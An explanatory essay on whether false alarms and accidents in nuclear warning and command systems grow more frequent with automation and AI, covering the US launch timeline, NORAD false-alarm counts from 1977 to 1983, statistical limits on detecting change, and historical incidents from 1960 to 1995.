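# Whether accidents in nuclear warning and command become more frequent as automation and AI grow

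## How nuclear warning and command work, and what counts as an accident

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, computers, links, command posts and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its nuclear forces. The American system has about 250 parts on the ground, in the air and in space, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a Russian system about as old and sprawling as the American one, a simpler and newer Chinese one, and Indian and Pakistani systems that keep their command hubs close to the political leadership.

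Computers have done much of the work in nuclear warning and command for decades. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems produced several false warnings of nuclear attack, and people recognized each one in time. Militaries now plan to add artificial intelligence (AI), which here means systems that learn most of their behavior from data. Many people worry that accidents will become more frequent as the systems grow more complex and do more of the work. Whether they are right depends on how the chain from sensor to launch order works and on what counts as an accident. The American chain is the best documented, so it serves as the example.

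### From a missile launch to an order

A Russian intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes that half hour minute by minute. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman, the American ICBM, and became a persistent critic of plans to fire quickly.

About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the heat of the rocket's exhaust. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to the command posts. The four main ones are the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian body in Colorado that assesses threats from the air and space; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and that center's alternate, for use if the Pentagon is out of action. By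 minute 4, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. If confidence is medium or high, officers bring the president and any advisers they can reach into a conference between minutes 4 and 9. The head of STRATCOM then has about a minute to brief the president on the threat and the possible responses.

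Ground radars first detect the missile between minutes 10 and 15. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) lists five radar sites with a range of about 3,000 miles, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. The radar tracks may or may not support the satellite warning, and computers use them to predict where the warheads will land.

On Blair's timeline, the president has to decide by about minute 17. The president proves his or her identity with a code from a card, and the Pentagon center turns the decision into an encrypted order of about 150 characters. Launch crews compare the authentication codes in the order with codes from their own safes. Five crews share control of each squadron of 50 ICBMs, and two crews can launch the missiles by turning their keys. The ICBMs start leaving their silos at minute 22, and the first Russian warheads explode at around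 minute 27. Missiles from American submarines follow some minutes later. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile after launch.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile launched from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about half the time, which would be roughly 15 minutes. In Blair's sequence, the launch order has not gone out by then.

Most detections never reach the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a pair of false alerts, describes three levels of conference that filter detections. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts compare their information until the NORAD commander judges whether North America faces a threat. If it might, officers call a threat assessment conference, which adds senior people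 such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and starts measures to help the forces survive. The third level, a missile attack conference, brings in the president.

Few alerts reached the higher levels of conference. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, many of them about harmless detections or a change in a sensor's position, and another 147 about possible threats. They held only four threat assessment conferences and had never held a missile attack conference. The names have changed somewhat since then. Knight-Boyle describes an emergency conference that becomes a "nuclear decision conference" once the president wants to discuss strike options. The officer in charge can also skip the earlier stages, and would probably call the president at once if the screens showed a massive surprise attack.

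### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical protection against a false warning is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor that use different physical principles should confirm an attack. An infrared satellite can register another hot event on the ground or in the atmosphere as a rocket. Radar avoids this error because it tracks solid objects, but it is subject to others. In October 1979, for example, a radar on the US west coast misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launched from a submarine.

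Writers differ on how binding dual phenomenology is. Saltini and colleagues state that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That is hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline, in which the president may be on the phone before any radar could have detected the missile, and Knight-Boyle points out that the president could order a launch before the radars report. *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) says the military would take no significant action on satellite data alone, except in the case of "early, substantial single-source evidence". Dual phenomenology seems best understood as a strong standard for judging evidence, since none of these writers describes a mechanism that would block an order if a second sensor had not confirmed the threat.

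The rule also protects only against errors in the sensors. Their data still pass through computers and communication links, and a fault there can make a screen show missiles that no sensor has detected, as a bad chip did in June 1980.

### The pressure to fire early

Time is short because US missile silos cannot move and Russia knows where they are. Launch on warning is the policy of firing back on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed, so that the missiles have left before their silos are hit. American officials often prefer the term "launch under attack". The growth of Soviet ICBM forces added to the pressure for this capability, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents. Insiders disagreed about the policy early on. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration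 official, attacked it in the press (National Security Archive, 2019). The Minuteman force stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended. The US government has said that it keeps the option to launch on warning but does not rely on it. The Pentagon now reports that China is moving toward a similar posture.

Estimates of the president's time to decide vary. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three minutes at best. Blair's timeline leaves about seven minutes between the briefing and the decision, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten. The estimates probably differ because they make different assumptions about how long assessment takes and how soon the order must be sent.

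Defenders of the prompt option reply that a president is free to wait, and that no sensible adviser would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. Critics think the deadline itself is the hazard, because a president who couldn't launch quickly would have to wait for better information. The dispute therefore depends largely on how people behave in those few minutes. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD, is less reassuring than the defenders. He concluded from watching many exercises that the president would very likely be uncertain at the critical moment.

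### Always and never

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never at any other time or for any other reason. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the tension between these two demands the "always/never" dilemma. War on the Rocks applies it to every nuclear-armed state. Deterrence seems to need retaliation to be certain even after a surprise attack, while safety needs a firm barrier against accident and unauthorized use.

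American design rules for nuclear warheads allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a premature nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and a one-in-a-million chance in each serious accident, such as a plane crash. Locks, codes and two-person procedures make a launch without a presidential order very unlikely. But these safeguards don't help if the president gives a valid order because of a false warning, since they are designed to let valid orders through.

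Warning is harder than locking because it requires inferring an attack from imperfect evidence. Winnefeld describes four possible outcomes. If the attack is real, the president either responds or fails to. If it is not real, the president either holds back, which Winnefeld counts as "merely a close call", or starts a nuclear war by mistake. Reducing the risk of failing to respond to a real attack tends to increase the risk of starting a war by mistake, and vice versa.

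A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between false warnings and missed attacks. A satellite and a radar each give a false indication on one quiet occasion in 1,000 and miss one real attack in 100, and their errors are independent. If commanders act only when both sensors agree, false warnings fall to one in a million, but commanders miss about two attacks in 100, since either sensor's failure is enough. If they act on either sensor alone, missed attacks fall to one in 10,000, but false warnings rise to about two in 1,000. The one-in-a-million figure does not hold if a single fault can mislead both sensors.

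The same choice arises within a single sensor. If the infrared detector is set to react to fainter signals, it picks up more launches but also more things that are not launches. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem". Better sensors or software can reduce both missed launches and false detections, and much of the case for AI in warning rests on that possibility, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

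False warnings can also undermine the "always" requirement. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion in the command posts even after officers had decided that the June 1980 data were wrong, and wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with bad data.

### A ladder of events

People use "accident" and "false alarm" for events of very different gravity. It helps to put them on a ladder.

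| Rung | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor ambiguity | A sensor detects something that might be a missile | A hot spot resembles rocket exhaust, and duty officers dismiss it |
| False warning | The system indicates an attack when there is none | A command post display shows missiles that do not exist |
| Precautionary alert | Commanders act to protect their forces | Bomber crews start their engines |
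| Near miss | At least one barrier to unintended nuclear use fails, without grave harm | Officers accept a false attack as real and call the president (hypothetical) |
| Unintended launch | Forces fire because of an error, or without a valid order | None has occurred |

Some events are hard to classify. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine in a training exercise, and the predicted landing area for one of them was unusual. The missiles were real and the sensors worked, but the detection was still a false warning if taken as a sign of attack.

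People disagree more about near misses. Bomber crews started their engines during the false alerts of June 1980, which Hart and Goldwater called a prudent step. They denied that the country had been close to nuclear war, since people had caught the electronic error. Someone else could count the same event as the failure of one safeguard. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, has called this problem "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase the Hudson Institute also uses. An error that someone catches is evidence both that the system is dangerous and that a safeguard worked. No way of counting near misses is neutral, so anyone who claims that accidents are becoming more frequent should say which level of event they are counting and whether they are dividing by years of operation, warnings handled or something else.

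### Automation, autonomy and AI

People in this debate often confuse automation, autonomy and AI. Automation means that a machine does a set task. For example, American warning software classifies an event and generates an alert when sensor data cross a preset threshold. Autonomy means that a machine can act without approval. The usual nuclear example is Russia's reported "Dead Hand", or Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order with little or no human involvement. AI would become part of the warning process if a model trained on past data, rather than a fixed rule, combined satellite and radar signals and classified them as showing a missile or not. Saltini and colleagues expect this to be one of the uses of AI.

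How much autonomy a system has is separate from whether it uses AI. A crude timer wired to a launch circuit would have a great deal of autonomy and no AI. A sophisticated model that only advises a duty officer has almost no autonomy on paper, but it has more in practice if the officer always accepts its advice.

### Three claims in one

"More automation means more accidents" bundles together three claims. One is that false warnings become more frequent. Another is that more of them get past the people who check them. The last is that an unintended launch becomes more likely. For launches that begin with a false warning, the three fit into a simple product:

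expected unintended launches per year = false warnings per year × share that people fail to catch × chance that an uncaught warning leads to a launch

The factors can change in different directions, as a made-up example shows. A system produces 100 false warnings a year and people fail to catch one in 1,000, so one goes uncaught every ten years. A new AI filter cuts the false warnings to ten a year, but the staff come to trust it and now miss one in 50. Uncaught warnings double, to one every five years. The government also adopts Winnefeld's proposal, an option to order a response that begins only after a few hours and that the president can cancel if no attack arrives. If this cuts the chance that an uncaught warning leads to a launch from one in ten to one in 100, the risk of launch falls to a fifth of its original level, even though uncaught warnings have doubled.

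The last factor also changes with politics. In 2018 a Hawaii state employee mistakenly sent residents an alert of an incoming missile, and a text message correcting it went out 38 minutes later. Knight-Boyle asks whether people would have assumed the alert was a mistake for that long if the United States had been in a crisis with a nuclear-armed adversary. This factor is the hardest of the three to estimate because no false warning has ever led to a nuclear launch.

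## Counting false alarms and working out whether their rate has changed

The number of false warnings per year should be the easiest of the three factors to measure, but the only long public series comes from the United States, covers at most eight years and ends in the mid-1980s. It counts meetings between duty officers, which roughly indicate how often the machines were wrong.

### The conference record

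In the first part of the series, Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Officers held another 78 display conferences on possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Doubling the half-year figures gives a yearly rate 2.8 times that of 1979 for routine conferences and 1.8 times for possible-threat conferences. Two of the four threat assessment conferences took place in 1979 and two in the first half of 1980, so their yearly rate doubled.

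Doubling half a year assumes that the other half will look the same, and it didn't. NORAD's totals for whole years appear in a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, Barbara Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
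| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

There were 3,815 routine conferences in 1980, well below the 4,318 expected from doubling the first-half count. There were 149 possible-threat conferences, slightly more than the expected 138. Officers held no threat assessment conferences in the second half of the year, so the apparent doubling in such conferences did not hold for the full year.

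The evidence for 1984 is only indirect. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, reported 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms from 1977 through 1984, or nearly three a week. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) still cites that total. NORAD held 999 possible-threat conferences from 1977 through 1983. If the Center counted the same conferences, the other 153 took place in 1984, 40% fewer than in 1983.

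The yearly figures seem to stop in 1983. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), the technical companion to a model of nuclear risk, described the public data as limited and still relied on the counts for 1977 to 1983. The series therefore cannot show whether false warnings have become more or less frequent in the past four decades.

### Why more conferences need not mean more danger

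Possible-threat conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, an increase far too large to be due to chance. When events are independent, a yearly count typically varies by about its own square root, so a count of 78 could easily have been 69 or 87 but would almost never have been 149.

A real rise in conferences could still have several causes. Marsh thought that the sensors were detecting more, that there was more to detect, and that officers had orders to confer more readily. More sensitive sensors had come into service, and operators had to calibrate and test them. The Soviet Union was testing more missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also revised the criteria for holding a display conference. NORAD tracked Soviet test launches even when intelligence had announced them in advance, and it added every detection to the permanent record.

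Routine conferences are even weaker evidence. Many of them followed a change to a sensor, so a year of upgrades produces a high count even if nothing goes wrong. NORAD also brought a new computer system into service in 1979, but the published totals do not separate its effect from those of other changes.

Dividing conferences by a measure of exposure, such as launches seen by the satellites, would help show whether the rate had changed. Possible-threat conferences rose from 78 in 1979 to 149 in 1980. If, to use invented figures, the satellites saw 100 Soviet test launches in 1979 and 200 in 1980, conferences per launch would have fallen slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75. The system would have been busier but no more prone to confusion.

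Threat assessment conferences became rarer while display conferences on possible threats became more common. From 1978 to 1980 officers held six threat assessment conferences and 297 display conferences. From 1981 to 1983 they held no threat assessment conferences and 659 display conferences. If the six had fallen at random across the seven years, the chance of none in the last three would be about 3.5%. Marsh credited NORAD's greater care after 1980, which may well be part of the explanation.

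But NORAD had also changed its practice. According to Marsh, by 1985 its commander would probably stop the process and look for a fault at headquarters if the sensor site did not confirm the threat. An event that led to a threat assessment conference in 1980 might have ended at the first stage in 1983, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement was real.

The choice of definition matters even more. Marsh criticized the researchers Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey for counting every possible-threat conference as a false alarm, and reserved the term for false indications that led to a threat assessment conference. NORAD's table gives 999 false alarms in seven years under the first definition and six under the second. Sennott and Crissey's definition is clearly too broad to measure machine error, since some of those conferences concerned real missiles on test flights, but Marsh's leaves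 out errors that officers caught early.

### What the counts leave out

Threat assessment conferences were few, but they are hard to count consistently because the officers on duty had to judge whether to call one and which kind to call. Declassified memos show how much depended on that judgment. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, joined the call on October 3, 1979. He wrote in Odom (1979), *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that the duty officer should technically have started another kind of conference, which would have brought in the secretary of defense. He wrote in Odom (1980), *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that the officers might have avoided calling the March 1980 conference, though he considered their decision prudent.

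The two false alerts of June 1980 are a clearer case. On June 3 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident, when all the command posts already believed the data were false. Three days later the computers produced almost identical information and some bomber crews started their engines again. This time officers did not raise the matter to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The official count therefore includes only the first alert. Sheena Phillips, in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, listed both and arrived at five conferences instead of four. There are so few events that counting one more raises the rate by a quarter.

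The list omits less serious errors. On March 5 and 6, 1980, test data entered the warning system as if they were real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Officers held a display conference each time and no forces reacted, so neither event is among Hart and Goldwater's four.

Before June 1980, NORAD kept no log of the times a computer or communications link sent out false information. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that this might happen two or three times a year. The two events in March and the two in June make four in about three months. The count is loose because one of the March events began with an operator's error, and NORAD set off the second June alert while trying to reproduce the first. The spokesmen's guess may have been too low, or 1980 may have been a bad year. Once an organization starts a log, recorded errors rise from zero even if the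 machines behave as before.

Insiders may have thought such events were common. After the false alert of November 1979, a State Department official (1979) noted that such alerts were not rare and found the complacency about handling them disturbing. The note gives no number, so it cannot fill the gap in the log.

Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction by making recent years look quiet. The government cleared Odom's October 1979 memo for release in 2013. The wider public learned of it from the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), more than 42 years after the event. At that pace, the public would learn of a false warning in 2020 in about 2062. A list of publicly known incidents will therefore tend to show fewer in recent years, whether or not safety has improved.

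Some events may never appear in the records. Alan Phillips, a physician and campaigner for the abolition of nuclear weapons, thinks in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* that many remain unknown because people wanted to avoid blame or protect their unit's reputation. He also mentions a Soviet officer who decided in September 1983 not to report an apparently grave warning because he believed, correctly, that it was false. A count of conferences will miss any error that officers don't report.

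The Soviet and Russian record is much thinner than the American one. Barrett and colleagues matched only two incidents to the American conference levels. They rated the 1983 satellite warning as roughly equivalent to a threat assessment conference, and the 1995 launch of a Norwegian scientific rocket as roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference. The main paper, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), assumes that the Soviet and Russian systems work much like the American one. This assumption may be reasonable in a model, but it cannot show whether the Soviet rate was higher or lower than the American rate. China, India and Pakistan have almost no recorded incidents to count.

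### Weapon accidents and the choice of denominator

Accidents to the weapons themselves show how much a rate depends on exposure. The Department of Defense's list of accidents involving American nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980 has 32 entries. Of these, 31 happened by the end of 1968, or about 1.6 a year. Only one happened in the next 12 years, the explosion of a Titan II missile in its silo in Arkansas in 1980, which makes about 0.08 a year, roughly a twentieth of the earlier rate.

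In January 1968 a B-52 bomber on airborne alert caught fire and crashed near Thule, Greenland, with nuclear weapons on board. The Air Force then stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock, which removed the risk that they would crash or collide with tankers on these flights. If accidents and the hours that weapons spent in the air both fell by a factor of 20, the risk per hour of flight might not have changed.

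Airborne alert can't explain the whole decline. At least ten of the accidents happened before 1958, when the Air Force had not yet begun these flights. The Air Force also replaced older aircraft and probably flew weapons less often for training and transport. Separating these causes would require the number of flying hours of each kind, which a list of accidents does not contain.

The right denominator depends on the question. People living under the flight paths care about accidents per year, and ending the flights made them safer even if flying had become no safer. An engineer checking whether a new aircraft is safer than the old one needs accidents per flight or per hour.

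Warning systems raise the same problem in a more extreme form. In 1980 NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. At an invented rate of one per second, that would be about 31 million messages a year. Three false messages a year would then be a very low error rate, about one in ten million, but the command posts would still face three false warnings a year.

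### What 66 years without a launch can rule out

Missile-warning radars have been in service for about 66 years, and no false warning has led to a nuclear launch. This limits how high the risk can plausibly have been. Suppose that such launches occur independently, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in 66 years is then

e^(−66*r*)

This chance falls to 5% when 66*r* is about 3, so *r* is about 3/66, or 4.5% a year. That is the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The rate is for all nuclear-armed states together.

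The bound is an upper limit, though people sometimes misread it as an estimate. At a rate of 1% a year, the chance of 66 years without a launch would be 52%. At 0.01% a year, it would be more than 99%. The record would be unsurprising at either rate, though one is a hundred times the other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that the Cold War "base rate of zero" does not reflect low risk. The calculation supports the weaker claim that a record of zero is compatible with both a low risk and one that most people would find alarming.

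The record of 66 years without a launch from a false warning counts against the highest estimates of risk. If such launches occurred at a rate of 10% a year, the chance of that record would be only about one in 700. Martin Hellman, in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, considers the present risk of nuclear war unacceptable, but calls a 10% yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war almost surely too high.

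The ceiling applies to an average over systems that changed a great deal. A new system starts with no record of its own. After ten years without a launch, its ceiling is 3/10, or 0.3 launches a year, which is too high to offer much reassurance. Anyone who applies the older record to a new system, with or without AI, has to argue that the new system is similar enough to the older ones.

### How long it would take to notice a doubling

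Launches are too rare to compare, so a change in the rate would have to show up in lesser events. Suppose an observer counts false warnings for the same number of years before and after a new system arrives. If the rate has not changed, each warning is equally likely to fall in either period. If it has doubled, about two-thirds will fall in the later one.

With only six events, a split of two and four could easily be chance. By the standard approximation, detecting a doubling in the rate takes about 54 events, 18 before the change and 36 after. This assumes a one-sided test with a 5% risk of reporting an increase when there is none, and 80% power, meaning that a real doubling is detected four times out of five. The time needed to observe that many events depends on how common they are.

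| Event | Starting rate | Time needed before the change, and again after it |
|---|---|---|
| Display conference on a possible threat | 78 a year, as in 1979 | About 3 months |
| False information from a computer or link | 2.5 a year, the middle of NORAD's guess | About 7 years |
| Threat assessment conference | 6 in 7 years | 21 years |
| An event that happens once a decade | 0.1 a year | 180 years |

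A bigger change could be detected sooner, and about eight events in all would be enough to show a tenfold rise. But a new system could double the rate of serious false warnings and be obsolete before there were enough of them to show the increase. Failure to find an increase is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. Only display conferences accumulate fast enough to reveal a change, but they are also the events most affected by changes in sensors, Soviet testing and official criteria.

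### When events come in clusters

Both calculations assume that events are independent, as do many models of accidental nuclear war. Marsh, for example, used this assumption to estimate that false alarms on two kinds of sensor would overlap less than once in 19,000 years. The alerts of June 3 and June 6, 1980, give good reason to doubt the assumption. Both came from the same faulty chip, so they are better evidence of one fault than of two. If every fault produced two false warnings, 54 warnings would represent only 27 faults. An observer would then need about twice as many warnings to detect a doubling, which would take 14 years on each side instead of seven.

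International crises produce larger clusters. Of the 20 mishaps in Alan Phillips's list, 11 belong to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 or the weeks before it. Some of the clustering probably comes from the attention historians have paid to the crisis, and Phillips chose the examples for their danger, so they are not a random sample. But the alert itself also caused errors. The military rushed unfinished radar stations into operation, and a unit that normally told radar operators about passing satellites had been given other work. On October 28, operators at two radar sites reported missiles that did not exist, in both cases partly because of a satellite.

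A crisis can also make the same error more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Blair's earlier research, write that NORAD would normally want dual phenomenology, meaning signals from two different kinds of sensor, before expressing high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, a positive signal from one kind could be enough. NORAD might even count the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack if it suspected sabotage. All three factors in the product could then rise together.

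Most of the 66 years were calm, so they provide little evidence about the risk in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues treat the Cuban missile crisis, when American forces spent 30 days on raised alert, as the main American case. They doubt that the brief alert of 1973 carried the same risk. At the 95% confidence level, one crisis without a launch rules out only launch probabilities above 95% per crisis. If the 1973 alert counts as a second crisis, the upper limit falls to 78%.

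## What caused the major false alarms

The best-known false alarms are better documented than the yearly counts. Two official inquiries and a series of declassified memos cover the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, some of them minute by minute, while accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rely mainly on later interviews. Seven episodes between 1960 and 1995 stand out. In five, a sensor detected something real that was not an attack. In the other two, the sensors were working properly, but a fault at NORAD made the screens show missiles that did not exist.

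### Real signals that looked like an attack

On October 5, 1960, a radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and its computers classified them as a mass missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the warning reached NORAD with 99.9% certainty. Accounts differ on how many missiles the warning indicated. Commonplace Facts (2025), a history blog, says nearly a thousand, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says dozens and adds that NORAD went to its highest alert level.

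A radar measures distance by timing echoes. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away returns in about 0.03 seconds, but one from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. If the computer matches that late echo to a more recent pulse, the Moon registers as a much closer object. The designers had evidently not allowed for this. Officers soon realized that the warning was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An attack was also implausible because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

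On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a falling rocket body for a missile and generated a launch report and a predicted point of impact. The Pentagon command center telephoned William Odom at four in the morning to report a missile from a submarine off the Oregon coast. According to the National Security Archive, Odom later called the experience "chilling" and described wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The alarm reached a threat assessment conference before officers established that there was no missile.

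On March 15, 1980, a Soviet submarine fired training missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. It was still the evening of March 14 in Washington. Early in a flight, the warning computers can only estimate a range of possible landing places, known as a threat fan. Odom reported that one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later, a threat assessment conference began and the president's airborne command post started to taxi. The conference ended after five minutes, when tracking showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

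Reflected sunlight probably caused the main Soviet false alarm. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, an alarm sounded in the bunker that controlled Oko, a new system of early-warning satellites. The screens showed one American ICBM launch and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the probable cause from the positions of the satellite and the Sun. Soviet designers had the satellites view the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that sunlight reflected from the ground would pass through a lot of air, which would absorb most of it. That night the satellite, an ICBM base in Montana and the Sun were in line, and high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight to the satellite with little air above them to absorb it.

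Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to judge whether the warning was real. Chatham House, a London research institute, bases its account of his decision on his later interviews. The system rated the warning as highly reliable, which he found suspicious in those conditions. Radar had not confirmed it, and the weather prevented a visual check. He also doubted that the United States would begin a war with five missiles from one base. He put the odds that the warning was real at 50/50 and reported a false alarm to his superiors. In the popular version, as in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he also judged the warning false but did not report the launches at all.

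On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometers, according to the US European Command (EUCOM). Russian computers classified it as a combat missile, according to Russian and Western accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). Its path resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, and Russian officers had been studying whether a single high-altitude explosion could blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Within minutes, the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

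A few more minutes of tracking were enough to show that the Kuril and Norwegian launches were not attacks, but Petrov had to decide before a second kind of sensor could check the warning.

### Test data on live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The data came from a simulated attack that NORAD was using to test its new 427M computers. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The computers automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the warning did not match their other information. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites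 had detected no launches. Officers concluded in under six minutes that the attack was not real.

By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that ICBM crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert and no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved. He had reason to be reassuring, but his memo was secret and he wrote it within two weeks of the event, so it is probably the better evidence. His account is still hard to reconcile with the title of the National Security Archive's 2020 collection, which says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway".

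Nobody fully explained how the test data reached the live screens. According to the National Security Archive, test software already running on the 427M "inexplicably" transferred its data to the regular display, and newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape were a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the failure, and a March 1980 letter left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money.

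Brown assured Carter that a recurrence was impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance warning. Four months later, on March 5 and 6, 1980, stray test data appeared. The data may have taken a different route, but the assurance had clearly been too broad.

### How zeros became missiles

The false alarms of June 1980 came from test messages that NORAD, as a precaution, sent continuously over its lines to the other command posts. The messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A chip in the multiplexer, the device that assembled the messages for transmission, began changing some of the zeros to 2s. Hart and Goldwater found that it was random which digits changed and which command post received them. A count of 000 could become 002, 200 or 220.

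NORAD's own screens showed the correct data because the error came later in the chain. The staff had no display of what they were sending, so they could not see that other command posts were receiving reports of an attack.

The first sign came on May 28, 1980, when SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Pentagon's alternate command center briefly showed 9,000. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody called a conference. The main alarm came six days later. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs it from official accounts that disagree on some details.

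| Time on June 3 (Washington) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything; SAC's display clears and the crews stop their engines |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
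| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally confirms that there is no attack |
| 2:57–2:58 | The conference ends, followed by SAC's alert |

At one point a display showed 220 ICBMs that had already landed. Podvig sees no good reason for the second conference, or even the first, since NORAD had given the all-clear at 2:28. He thinks officers followed their checklists when they should have trusted their judgment.

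When NORAD reproduced the error on June 6, SAC's crews started their engines again, even though everyone now knew the system could produce such errors. The display conference ended after about two minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

The chip was probably the cause, but this is not certain. Laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins, and engineers blamed the chip itself. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again, according to the National Security Archive. Podvig also points out that stray 2s do not explain the 9,000 missiles of May 28 or the display of six on June 6.

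### The repairs

NORAD's most important repair was to change the test message, which it could do without knowing which part had failed. The new message gave only the state of the line and had no space for numbers of missiles, so a corrupted test message could no longer look like an attack.

NORAD also added an error-checking code called a cyclic redundancy check, which works much like a remainder in long division. Suppose the sender divides the missile count by 7 and attaches the remainder. For a count of 000, the remainder is 0. If a faulty chip then changes the count to 200, the receiver divides 200 by 7, gets a remainder of 4 instead of 0, and rejects the message. Real codes use binary arithmetic and longer remainders. The sender must calculate the remainder before the message reaches the faulty part, because a remainder calculated from the altered count would match it. NORAD therefore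 needed a check that covered the whole path, and it also wrote programs to compare the outgoing message with the original data.

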